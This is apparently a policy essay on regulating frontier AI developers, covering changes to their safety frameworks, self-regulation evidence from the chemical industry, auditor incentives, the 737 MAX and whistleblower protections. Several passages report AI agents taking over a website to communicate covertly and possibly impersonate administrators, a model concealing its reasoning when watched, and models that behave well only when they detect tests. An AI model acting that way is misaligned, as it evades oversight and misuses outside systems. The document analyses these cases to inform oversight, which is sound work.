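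Anthropic provides a mild example of slippage. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, reported the delay and extended the interval to six months. The old rule had become inconvenient, but Anthropic had also learned from applying it that the short interval led staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. A government would probably have accepted some extension, though not necessarily a doubling.

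The May 2025 change to the security standard is more doubtful. It loosened a rule days before the rule first applied. Anthropic's explanation cited no new evidence and rested on an argument about likely attackers that the company could have made when it wrote the standard. The argument may still be right, but a company that reconsiders a standard only when it is about to apply is more likely to notice errors that make the standard too strict than errors that make it too lax.

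Changes to definitions deserve the same scrutiny. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. It clarified the newer threshold in April and again in July. The April version requires AI to double the pace of progress. Readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic says both changes express what it had meant all along. Outsiders cannot check this, but both times Anthropic chose the reading under which a model would cross the threshold later.

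Losing a rule matters less if the developer replaces it with something of similar strength. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 replaced a broad promise to stop with reports, reviews and narrower promises to delay. Outsiders learn more from the reports, but publishing a report does not prevent a developer from releasing a model. Over the two years, Anthropic's procedural duties mostly grew while its duties to delay became narrower, as one would expect if commercial pressure were shaping the revisions. The collective-action argument also predicts this pattern. A government might even agree with that argument, but it would probably still want to decide for itself whether competitors had become careless enough to justify going ahead.

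When a developer's reasons for changing its framework are hard to judge, comparing it with other developers can help. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Both companies had access to much the same research, so the research did not force OpenAI to drop persuasion. The comparison does not prove slippage, because Google DeepMind defined the danger more narrowly and OpenAI kept some protections elsewhere.

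Astra tested OpenAI's framework more severely. The 2025 version required the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have Critical capabilities, and on 18 August it still described the update as future work. Much of the work on Astra had stopped by then, but some training and evaluation continued under stricter security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

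Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the stricter security of August counts as specifying adequate safeguards and whether "halt" allows some training to continue. The framework does not answer either question, so OpenAI decided both when it had a product almost ready to sell. A government could have judged the decision more easily if OpenAI had published its standard for Critical models before it had such a model.

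## Screening: which firms are trusted to regulate themselves

A government that does not want to rely on a developer's interpretation of its own promises could try to pick trustworthy developers in advance. Such screening is the usual remedy for hidden type, but it is hard to apply to an industry that regulates itself.

### Joining for cover

A government that lets an industry regulate itself cannot choose which firms do so. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and without a licensing system nobody can exclude any of them. An industry body has little more choice. Lenox points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003) that antitrust law stops American companies from forcing competitors into a scheme or jointly punishing them for staying out. A scheme can expel a member but can do little else to it.

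Firms choose whether to join a self-regulation scheme, and they join for different reasons. A large, well-known company may join because a competitor's accident would damage its own reputation. A careless company may join to hide its carelessness. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe a "smoke screen" that makes members look alike to outsiders. After an accident, a member can also argue that it followed accepted practice. If outsiders cannot check what members do, the firms most likely to have an accident benefit most from this protection. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the firms its founders least want.

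Lenox sorts firms into four groups. Leaders join a self-regulatory program and take precautions, while laggards join but don't take them. Loners take precautions without joining, and free riders do neither. Knowing whether a firm has joined is therefore not enough to tell whether it takes precautions.

### Who joined Responsible Care

The best evidence on adverse selection comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Its main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all members to adopt it. Jennifer Nash found that such programmes emerge in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

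Responsible Care's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company had to keep reducing its waste but chose by how much, and its chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. In the program's first decade, the trade association that ran it expelled no members for falling short.

King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and sector of the industry. They also measured how polluting each company's sectors were, since making some synthetic fibres releases far more toxic material than making industrial gases.

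Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members in 1990 (coefficient 0.237), and so were companies in dirtier branches (0.448). For a company with the sample's average chance of membership, 8.6 percent, the statistical model implies that being one standard deviation dirtier than its peers would raise the chance to about 12 percent, and working in branches one standard deviation dirtier would raise it to about 20 percent.

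The smaller effect is the better evidence of adverse selection. A company in a dirty branch of the industry may be careful and still have good reason to worry about lawsuits, but a company that pollutes more than similar companies is doing worse at something it could control. King and Lenox acknowledge, however, that members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly than nonmembers and so looked dirtier than they were.

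### What members did after joining

Members could also have become worse because they joined. If membership protects a company from criticism, the company has less reason to spend money on cutting pollution. This is moral hazard, and it calls for a different remedy, because better screening would keep out companies that were already careless but would not stop a decent company from becoming careless after it joined.

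King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than comparable companies after 1990. The gap was about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself, before and after joining or leaving. But few companies joined or left during those years, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

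King and Lenox's comparison of the years before and after the programme began is more revealing. Before 1990, the association's members and other companies were cutting their emissions at similar rates. Afterwards, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. Adverse selection alone cannot easily explain this difference, because most members had joined the association before the programme existed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure towards companies that had not joined, as one would expect if membership shielded companies from that pressure.

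Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used another method to separate the two explanations. They looked for reasons to join the programme that were unrelated to the plant under study. Local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes when pressure elsewhere leads Dow to join, membership is the likely cause.

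Their final estimates, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining offset nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier draft that covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee found no improvement on average, and found increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some comparisons. The method would also fail if cleaning up one plant made it cheaper for a company to clean up its others.

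The results in the draft also showed signs of adverse selection, since companies that had more trouble cutting pollution tended to join. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

Some evidence on accidents favours the programme. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the same two researchers found Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants between 1988 and 2001. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found that members no longer had an advantage, perhaps because other companies had caught up. Li and colleagues think safety rules are in every plant's own interest. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, whereas much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours.

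### Expulsion and certification

A programme that expels members can deter careless companies without examining applicants, because companies that expect to be expelled have little reason to apply. Lenox and Nash tested this in 2003 with more than 4,000 companies and four programmes in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. By Lenox's account, at least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies and another cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had expelled members in the past, and the less successful ones had not. Lenox presents expulsion as a likely but unproven explanation. The study covered only four programmes, which also differed in other ways.

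The chemical industry chose outside certification instead. It responded to the early findings in the Duke Chronicle (2002), saying it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005, it also required every member to be certified by an independent auditor.

Certification seems to have made little difference. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on members' emissions compared with those of other plants. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain that auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether its emissions are low. A company with high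 emissions could therefore pass if it had such a system.

These results are hard to reconcile with more favourable accounts of Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but gives no figure for other companies. In King and Lenox's data, toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, while members did no better than other firms.

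### A menu of two tracks

A regulator that cannot tell which firms are safe can find out by offering them a choice of regulatory tracks, much as an insurer learns about its customers from the contracts they choose. One track could involve deep inspection and the other heavy liability.

Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of damage. Each year a safe firm has a 2 percent chance of causing one and a risky firm has a 6 percent chance, and only the firm knows which type it is. On the liability track, nobody inspects the firm, but it pays for all the damage it causes. On the inspection track, it spends $5 million to give inspectors full access, and in return the law protects it from claims. If the inspectors find a serious danger, the firm must withdraw its AI model at a cost of $200 million. They would find one at 2 percent of safe firms and 50 percent of risky firms.

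| Firm | Expected cost of inspection | Expected cost of liability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $9 million | $20 million | Inspection |
| Risky | $105 million | $60 million | Liability |

The regulator learns each firm's type from its choice. The menu also gives the risky firm a reason to become safe, because it could then switch to the inspection track and cut its expected cost from $60 million to $9 million. The firm would therefore gain by spending up to $51 million a year on becoming safe.

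The menu separates safe firms from risky ones only if inspectors are good at finding danger. If they found it at only 20 percent of risky firms, inspection would cost a risky firm $45 million. The risky firm would then choose inspection too and gain protection from claims, much as a polluter could use Responsible Care as cover. If inspection cost every firm $30 million and found nothing, the safe firm would choose liability and the risky firm would choose inspection, so a regulator that trusted inspected firms would be trusting the risky ones.

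Liability can screen firms only if they can pay the damages. If neither firm could pay more than $300 million, the expected cost of liability would fall to $6 million for the safe firm and $18 million for the risky one. Both would choose liability, so the regulator couldn't tell from their choices which firm was safe.

### When a firm does not know its own type

The example assumes that each firm knows how dangerous it is. Suppose instead that each firm thinks it is equally likely to be safe or risky. Each then expects inspection to cost $57 million and liability to cost $40 million, and both choose liability. If both are 90 percent sure they are safe, each expects inspection to cost $18.6 million and liability $24 million, and both choose inspection.

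With these numbers, a firm chooses inspection if it is more than about 80 percent sure that it is safe, so the menu sorts firms by their confidence. An overconfident risky firm chooses inspection along with the safe firms, and inspectors miss its danger half the time. A careful firm that knows how little it understands its models may choose liability and look risky.

AI developers can easily be in this position. If OpenAI had been offered such a menu a few months before the Hugging Face attack, it would have chosen while underestimating its own model.

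In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose a more general menu, in which an AI company bets its own money on its model. The company pays an entry fee and picks one of several licences, each letting it earn more or less depending on the model's test results. If the fee is $10 million and a licence earns $30 million when the model passes a test and nothing when it fails, only a company with more than a one-in-three chance of passing can expect to profit by entering.

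Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu can admit every compliant company and keep out all the others only if, roughly, mixing two forbidden models never produces a permitted one. Suppose a rule forbids hiring software to favour either sex by more than 5 percentage points. One program favours men by 10 points and another favours women by 10. A company that switches between them at random favours neither sex overall, so it complies. But its expected earnings from any licence are the average of what the two programs would earn. If both programs lose money on every licence, the mixture does too, so no menu of this kind can enforce the rule perfectly.

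The condition can help a regulator word a rule, but it does not solve the problem that a company may not know how its own AI model will perform. In the basic model, a company decides whether to enter as if it were certain of this.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union lets developers of general-purpose AI models choose how to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models bind a company whether or not it signs the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, but a signatory can show that it meets them by following the code. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of such models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced ones.

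In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had counted 26 early signatories.

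The European Commission promised companies that sign the EU's AI code of practice more predictability and less paperwork, and said it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Signatories can also join a task force that coordinates on guidance and first met in January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies, and may face more scrutiny (ITPro, *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*).

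Careless companies like predictability and less paperwork as much as careful ones do. For the code to separate them, following it would have to cost a careless company much more than a careful one. It could, because the code's measures against misuse and cyberattacks are extensive, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. But a company bears that extra cost only if somebody checks, and the first signatories signed a year before the EU could enforce these rules. The EU's AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even companies that sign can face questions, and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

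Meta's refusal to sign the code is a poor measure of how careful the company is. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025). Meta may have wanted to avoid the safety measures, or it may have objected to the rest of the code and planned to comply in its own way, like one of Lenox's loners. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so a developer can accept that chapter and reject the other two. Meta did sign the White House's Joint Commitment in 2026, which has no known penalty. This weakly suggests that legal exposure bothered Meta more than making safety promises did.

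So far the code has not separated developers by their safety records either. Of the four developers that have disclosed attacks by their models on outside systems, all but Meta have signed it. A proper test would need several years of comparable data on members and non-members, from before and after the members joined, like the data King and Lenox had for the chemical industry. No such public record exists for AI developers.

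### Revenue and computing-power thresholds

A law can avoid self-selection by covering every developer above a certain size, which it might measure by company revenue or by the computing power used to train a model. Developers then can't join just to shield themselves from scrutiny, because participation isn't voluntary.

Thresholds based on computing power can identify the companies whose models could do the most harm, since models that take more computing power to train tend to be more capable. Revenue also indicates whether a company can afford safety staff and pay for the damage it causes, which matters for any regulatory track that relies on liability. Computing power and revenue are both much easier to measure than how careful a company is.

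But a company's size is a poor guide to how careful it is. Among the chemical companies King and Lenox studied, the correlation between a company's size and how dirty it was compared with its peers was −0.011, which is practically zero. A threshold based on number of employees would have done almost nothing to identify the companies that polluted more than they needed to. The same could be true of AI developers, although nobody has comparable figures for them.

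Thresholds can also miss dangerous developers. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors may train a very capable model before it has sold anything, so a revenue threshold would miss it. A computing-power threshold would cover it, but goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes eight times the threshold to train today will take no more than the threshold in three years. A law could cover any developer that exceeds either threshold, but it would then include some large companies whose models pose little danger, and would still miss a small company that trains a dangerous model with little computing power.

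## Monitoring: self-reports, auditors and whistleblowers

A size threshold subjects careful and careless developers to the same law, so a government still has to find out what each developer does. It can check for itself, rely on someone else to check, or wait for a complaint.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) describes two ways for a legislature to supervise government agencies. In a police patrol, the legislature examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With a fire alarm, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in only when somebody complains.

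McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to prefer fire alarms to patrols. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time on conduct that troubles nobody, and they can miss serious violations because they see only a sample. With a fire alarm, the people affected do much of the monitoring, and legislators get the credit for helping them.

Monitoring through complaints works if somebody outside the agency notices the violation, knows who caused it and complains while there is still time to act. A farmer can do all of this when an agency wrongly refuses to pay a subsidy, but people harmed by AI often cannot.

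| Harm | Who outside the developer would notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | The user or a doctor | Often soon, sometimes after an injury |
| An AI agent misusing a website | The site's operators or independent researchers | Perhaps after days or weeks |
| Theft of a model's weights | Possibly nobody | When a copy turns up, if it ever does |
| Help with making a biological weapon | The victims | After the attack |
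| A model deceiving staff in internal tests | Nobody | Only if the developer or its staff tell someone |

The situation in the second row has already occurred. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites outside researchers who found that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over a website and used it for weeks to communicate with each other. The agents also used anonymity tools and may have impersonated the site's administrators. Outsiders raised the alarm only after weeks, and it presumably helped that the agents had identified themselves. Blumenthal also complains that GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew someone was watching. He knew this only because OpenAI had disclosed it.

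Fire alarms are therefore reasonable for everyday harms to users, but close to useless for dangers that stay inside the company until it is too late. Those dangers need patrols, but adding patrols does not always help much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan doubled the rate of pollution inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The extra inspections went to random plants within the group, and compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors who chose their own targets found more of the extreme polluters, and the economists estimated that the visits inspectors chose cut pollution three times as much as the random ones.

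A regulator of AI has few companies to visit, so it could inspect all of them. But staff at each company run far more tests than an inspector could read about, so the regulator would need someone to tell it where to look.

### Why an auditor is a second agent

A government that lacks the staff to inspect developers can require them to hire auditors. The auditor then acts for the government too, but has its own interests and knows more than the government about how careful the audit was. The government therefore still faces a problem of hidden action, which now involves the auditor's effort as well as the developer's.

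Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another four years. It then finds a serious flaw. If it reports the flaw, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will replace the auditor, so reporting it has an expected cost of $1 million. If it leaves the flaw out, there is a 5 percent chance that the flaw will become known anyway and cost the auditor $10 million in lost business elsewhere, which is an expected cost of $500,000. An auditor that cares only about money would therefore leave the flaw out.

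A government could change this in two ways. It could assign auditors itself, so that the developer could no longer replace an auditor for being honest and honesty would cost the auditor nothing. It could also recheck one audit in five. If the rechecks always found what the auditor had left out, the chance of exposure would rise from 5 to 24 percent, and the expected cost of silence would rise to $2.4 million.

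The usual reply is that auditors need a good reputation to stay in business. In the example, reputation is enough when a flaw has more than a 10 percent chance of being discovered without the auditor reporting it. It protects the public much less against a flaw that will probably never cause an accident but could cause a terrible one. Even a large reputation may not be enough. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the energy company Enron, whose accounts it had approved, turned out to have hidden huge debts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

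### The Gujarat audit experiment

The same four economists tested these ideas in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor, and each plant chose and paid its own. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system.

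In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a favourable report. Independent engineers also measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of the plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, the reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they too reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more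 honest people.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

This is unusually strong evidence that the way an auditor gets work and pay affects what it reports. But the experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. The regulator could also close a plant, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest report. A second engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and get nearly the same number, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, which would make back-checks on AI audits less conclusive. Back-checks would work best on the repeatable parts of an audit,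 such as running the same tests on the same version of a model.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An agent can also supply its own inspectors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. Boeing selected and paid them, and they reported to its managers. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

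Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A US House committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international panel of aviation authorities all found serious weaknesses in how the FAA had delegated its work.

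The House committee's 2020 report shows how the arrangement failed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

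The inspector general found that the FAA's certification engineers did not know Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The international panel likewise concluded that the agency understood too little of how MCAS worked. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. An agency that reviews only a few parts of a project can easily miss how a change in one part affects the others.

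The trouble was that Boeing's managers could put pressure on the FAA's representatives, and that the agency had delegated work on a new feature it did not yet understand. Delegation itself was not obviously a mistake. American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system for many years, and the FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

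Congress addressed both problems in a law passed in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve each representative individually and to check the assumptions behind a new safety-critical feature before delegating its approval. It also bars manufacturers from interfering with the representatives' work and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. In 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make retaliation harder, but that it was still possible.

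In 2019 the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing's supervision of its factory, but it also criticised the FAA's inspections for failing to catch repeated problems with the company's records. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of the certification work to Boeing, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This gives the FAA a regular sample of its own to compare with Boeing's work.

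### Who chooses the monitors of AI developers

AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models. Their staff know the models best, but their employer can reassign them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, the third safety group it had dismantled. The article does not show that the attack led to the decision, and the staff may be doing similar work elsewhere in the company. But OpenAI did not need outside approval for the change, whereas Boeing now needs the FAA's approval to appoint a representative.

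Outside evaluators are more independent but depend on the developer for access. OpenAI describes giving them early versions of a model, selected test results and versions with fewer safeguards. Some could also read the model's written reasoning, which helps reveal whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test. Ordinary customers do not get this access. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, published a detailed report, which shows that an invited evaluator can do serious work. Still, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose not to invite it again. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but developers can still deny it access.

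The auditors promised in the Joint Commitment are closer to the Gujarat auditors under the old system. The Commitment calls for an "independent external auditor" to assess whether a company's internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the text does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them, or agree to an audit that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the text does have these gaps.

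The December deadlines did not fill these gaps. The White House says only that the auditor is to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It is unclear whether the auditor is to watch the models or only check the company's controls. The companies are also due to hire the auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards for those controls.

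Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers with revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also list its conflicts of interest and name everyone who took part in the audit.

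These rules would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a favourable report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law does not prevent it from choosing a more agreeable one the next year. The law also does not provide for back-checks. An auditor can therefore obey every rule on independence and still have a reason to please the developer, because it hopes to be hired again.

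| Monitor | Who picks it | Who pays it | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test team | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Outside evaluator | Developer, by granting access | Developer, donors or a government | Developer, by withdrawing access |
| Joint Commitment auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, with no published restriction |
| Illinois auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, at least once a year |
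| Auditor in the Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central fund | Researchers and regulator |

Illinois could adopt the arrangement in the last row without changing much. Its law already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, through fees they pay to the state's emergency management agency. The agency could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors. But with only a few developers and perhaps a handful of competent audit firms, assignment could not be as random as in Gujarat. The audit firms might also want consulting work from the companies they audit.

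Federal legislators have considered a different remedy, a bipartisan draft bill under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit developers (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). An auditor could then lose its licence for careless work, which would give it more reason to report problems. But developers would still hire the auditors, so an auditor could still lose a client by reporting them.

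### How a developer can pass without being safe

Even an honest auditor may approve a dangerous AI model. Singh and colleagues note that regulators often have only black-box access, which means they can give a model tasks and see its answers but cannot inspect its inner workings or training. They must judge it from a limited number of tests, while the company knows far more about the model's weaknesses.

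Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 1,000 tasks. An auditor who gives it 300 tasks has a 74 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 1,000 times a day. The auditor would need almost 3,000 tasks without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

Auditing is harder when a model can recognise tests. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it detects nine tests out of ten, the auditor learns no more from 3,000 tasks than from 300 that the model does not recognise as tests. Reading the model's reasoning may help, but only if the model does not hide what matters.

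The developer could also order several small tests and publish the best result. In this example, each independent set of 300 tasks has a 26 percent chance of exposing the danger, but the chance that three sets all expose it is less than 2 percent, so the developer would almost always have a clean report to publish. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register every test before it begins and report all the results.

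Access rules can weaken an audit too. The Illinois law gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets and security, which matters when a leak could help someone steal a model. They also make it harder for auditors to support a disputed finding and for others to check their work.

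The state will see less than the auditor does. The developer sends the state a copy of the report with whatever redactions the developer considers necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must keep the full version, but DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to it. Officials will therefore have trouble telling whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

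Probably the most serious limitation is that the auditor judges the developer largely against standards the developer wrote. An Illinois auditor checks mainly whether the company has published a safety framework that covers the required subjects and whether it follows it. A company that promises little in its framework can pass by doing little. The chemical industry's certification had the same weakness, since a plant with high emissions could pass by having a management system. The Illinois audit could still reveal a great deal about a company that makes demanding promises and breaks them, but a company could avoid that embarrassment by promising less.

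### Staff as monitors

Employees see things that auditors would not know to ask about. The best evidence on how much they reveal comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

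Employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. Among those whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The study could count only frauds that somebody eventually discovered, so it provides little evidence of how many employees kept quiet.

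On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had shared, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

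The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

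The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets with an outside organisation, even a trusted one, and OpenAI may be unable to describe the breach without revealing the secrets again. But OpenAI has not given an account as specific as the researchers'. The messages would help most, and an independent reviewer could read them in confidence and judge whether sending them broke the policy.

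The dismissals could weaken monitoring even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Other employees do not know exactly what was forbidden, so the safest choice for them is to tell evaluators less. The three researchers feared that the company's statements about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement. Outside evaluators depend heavily on candid conversations with staff, who can tell them which records to request. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, since outside researchers and journalists have uncovered some incidents, but it is true of most of what happens in internal tests.

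Legal protection might not have helped the three researchers much. The Illinois law will protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state officials, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not include outside evaluators such as METR among these recipients. An engineer without safety duties who notices a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

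DLA Piper reports that Illinois took these protections from California's law and that New York's law has none. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments to the California law had narrowed the group of people it protects and weakened other safeguards. At the end of October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urging the company to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

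Illinois also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports with its directors every quarter, except those about the directors. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack might have reached the board this way. But anonymity offers little protection when only two or three people know about a problem.

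### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

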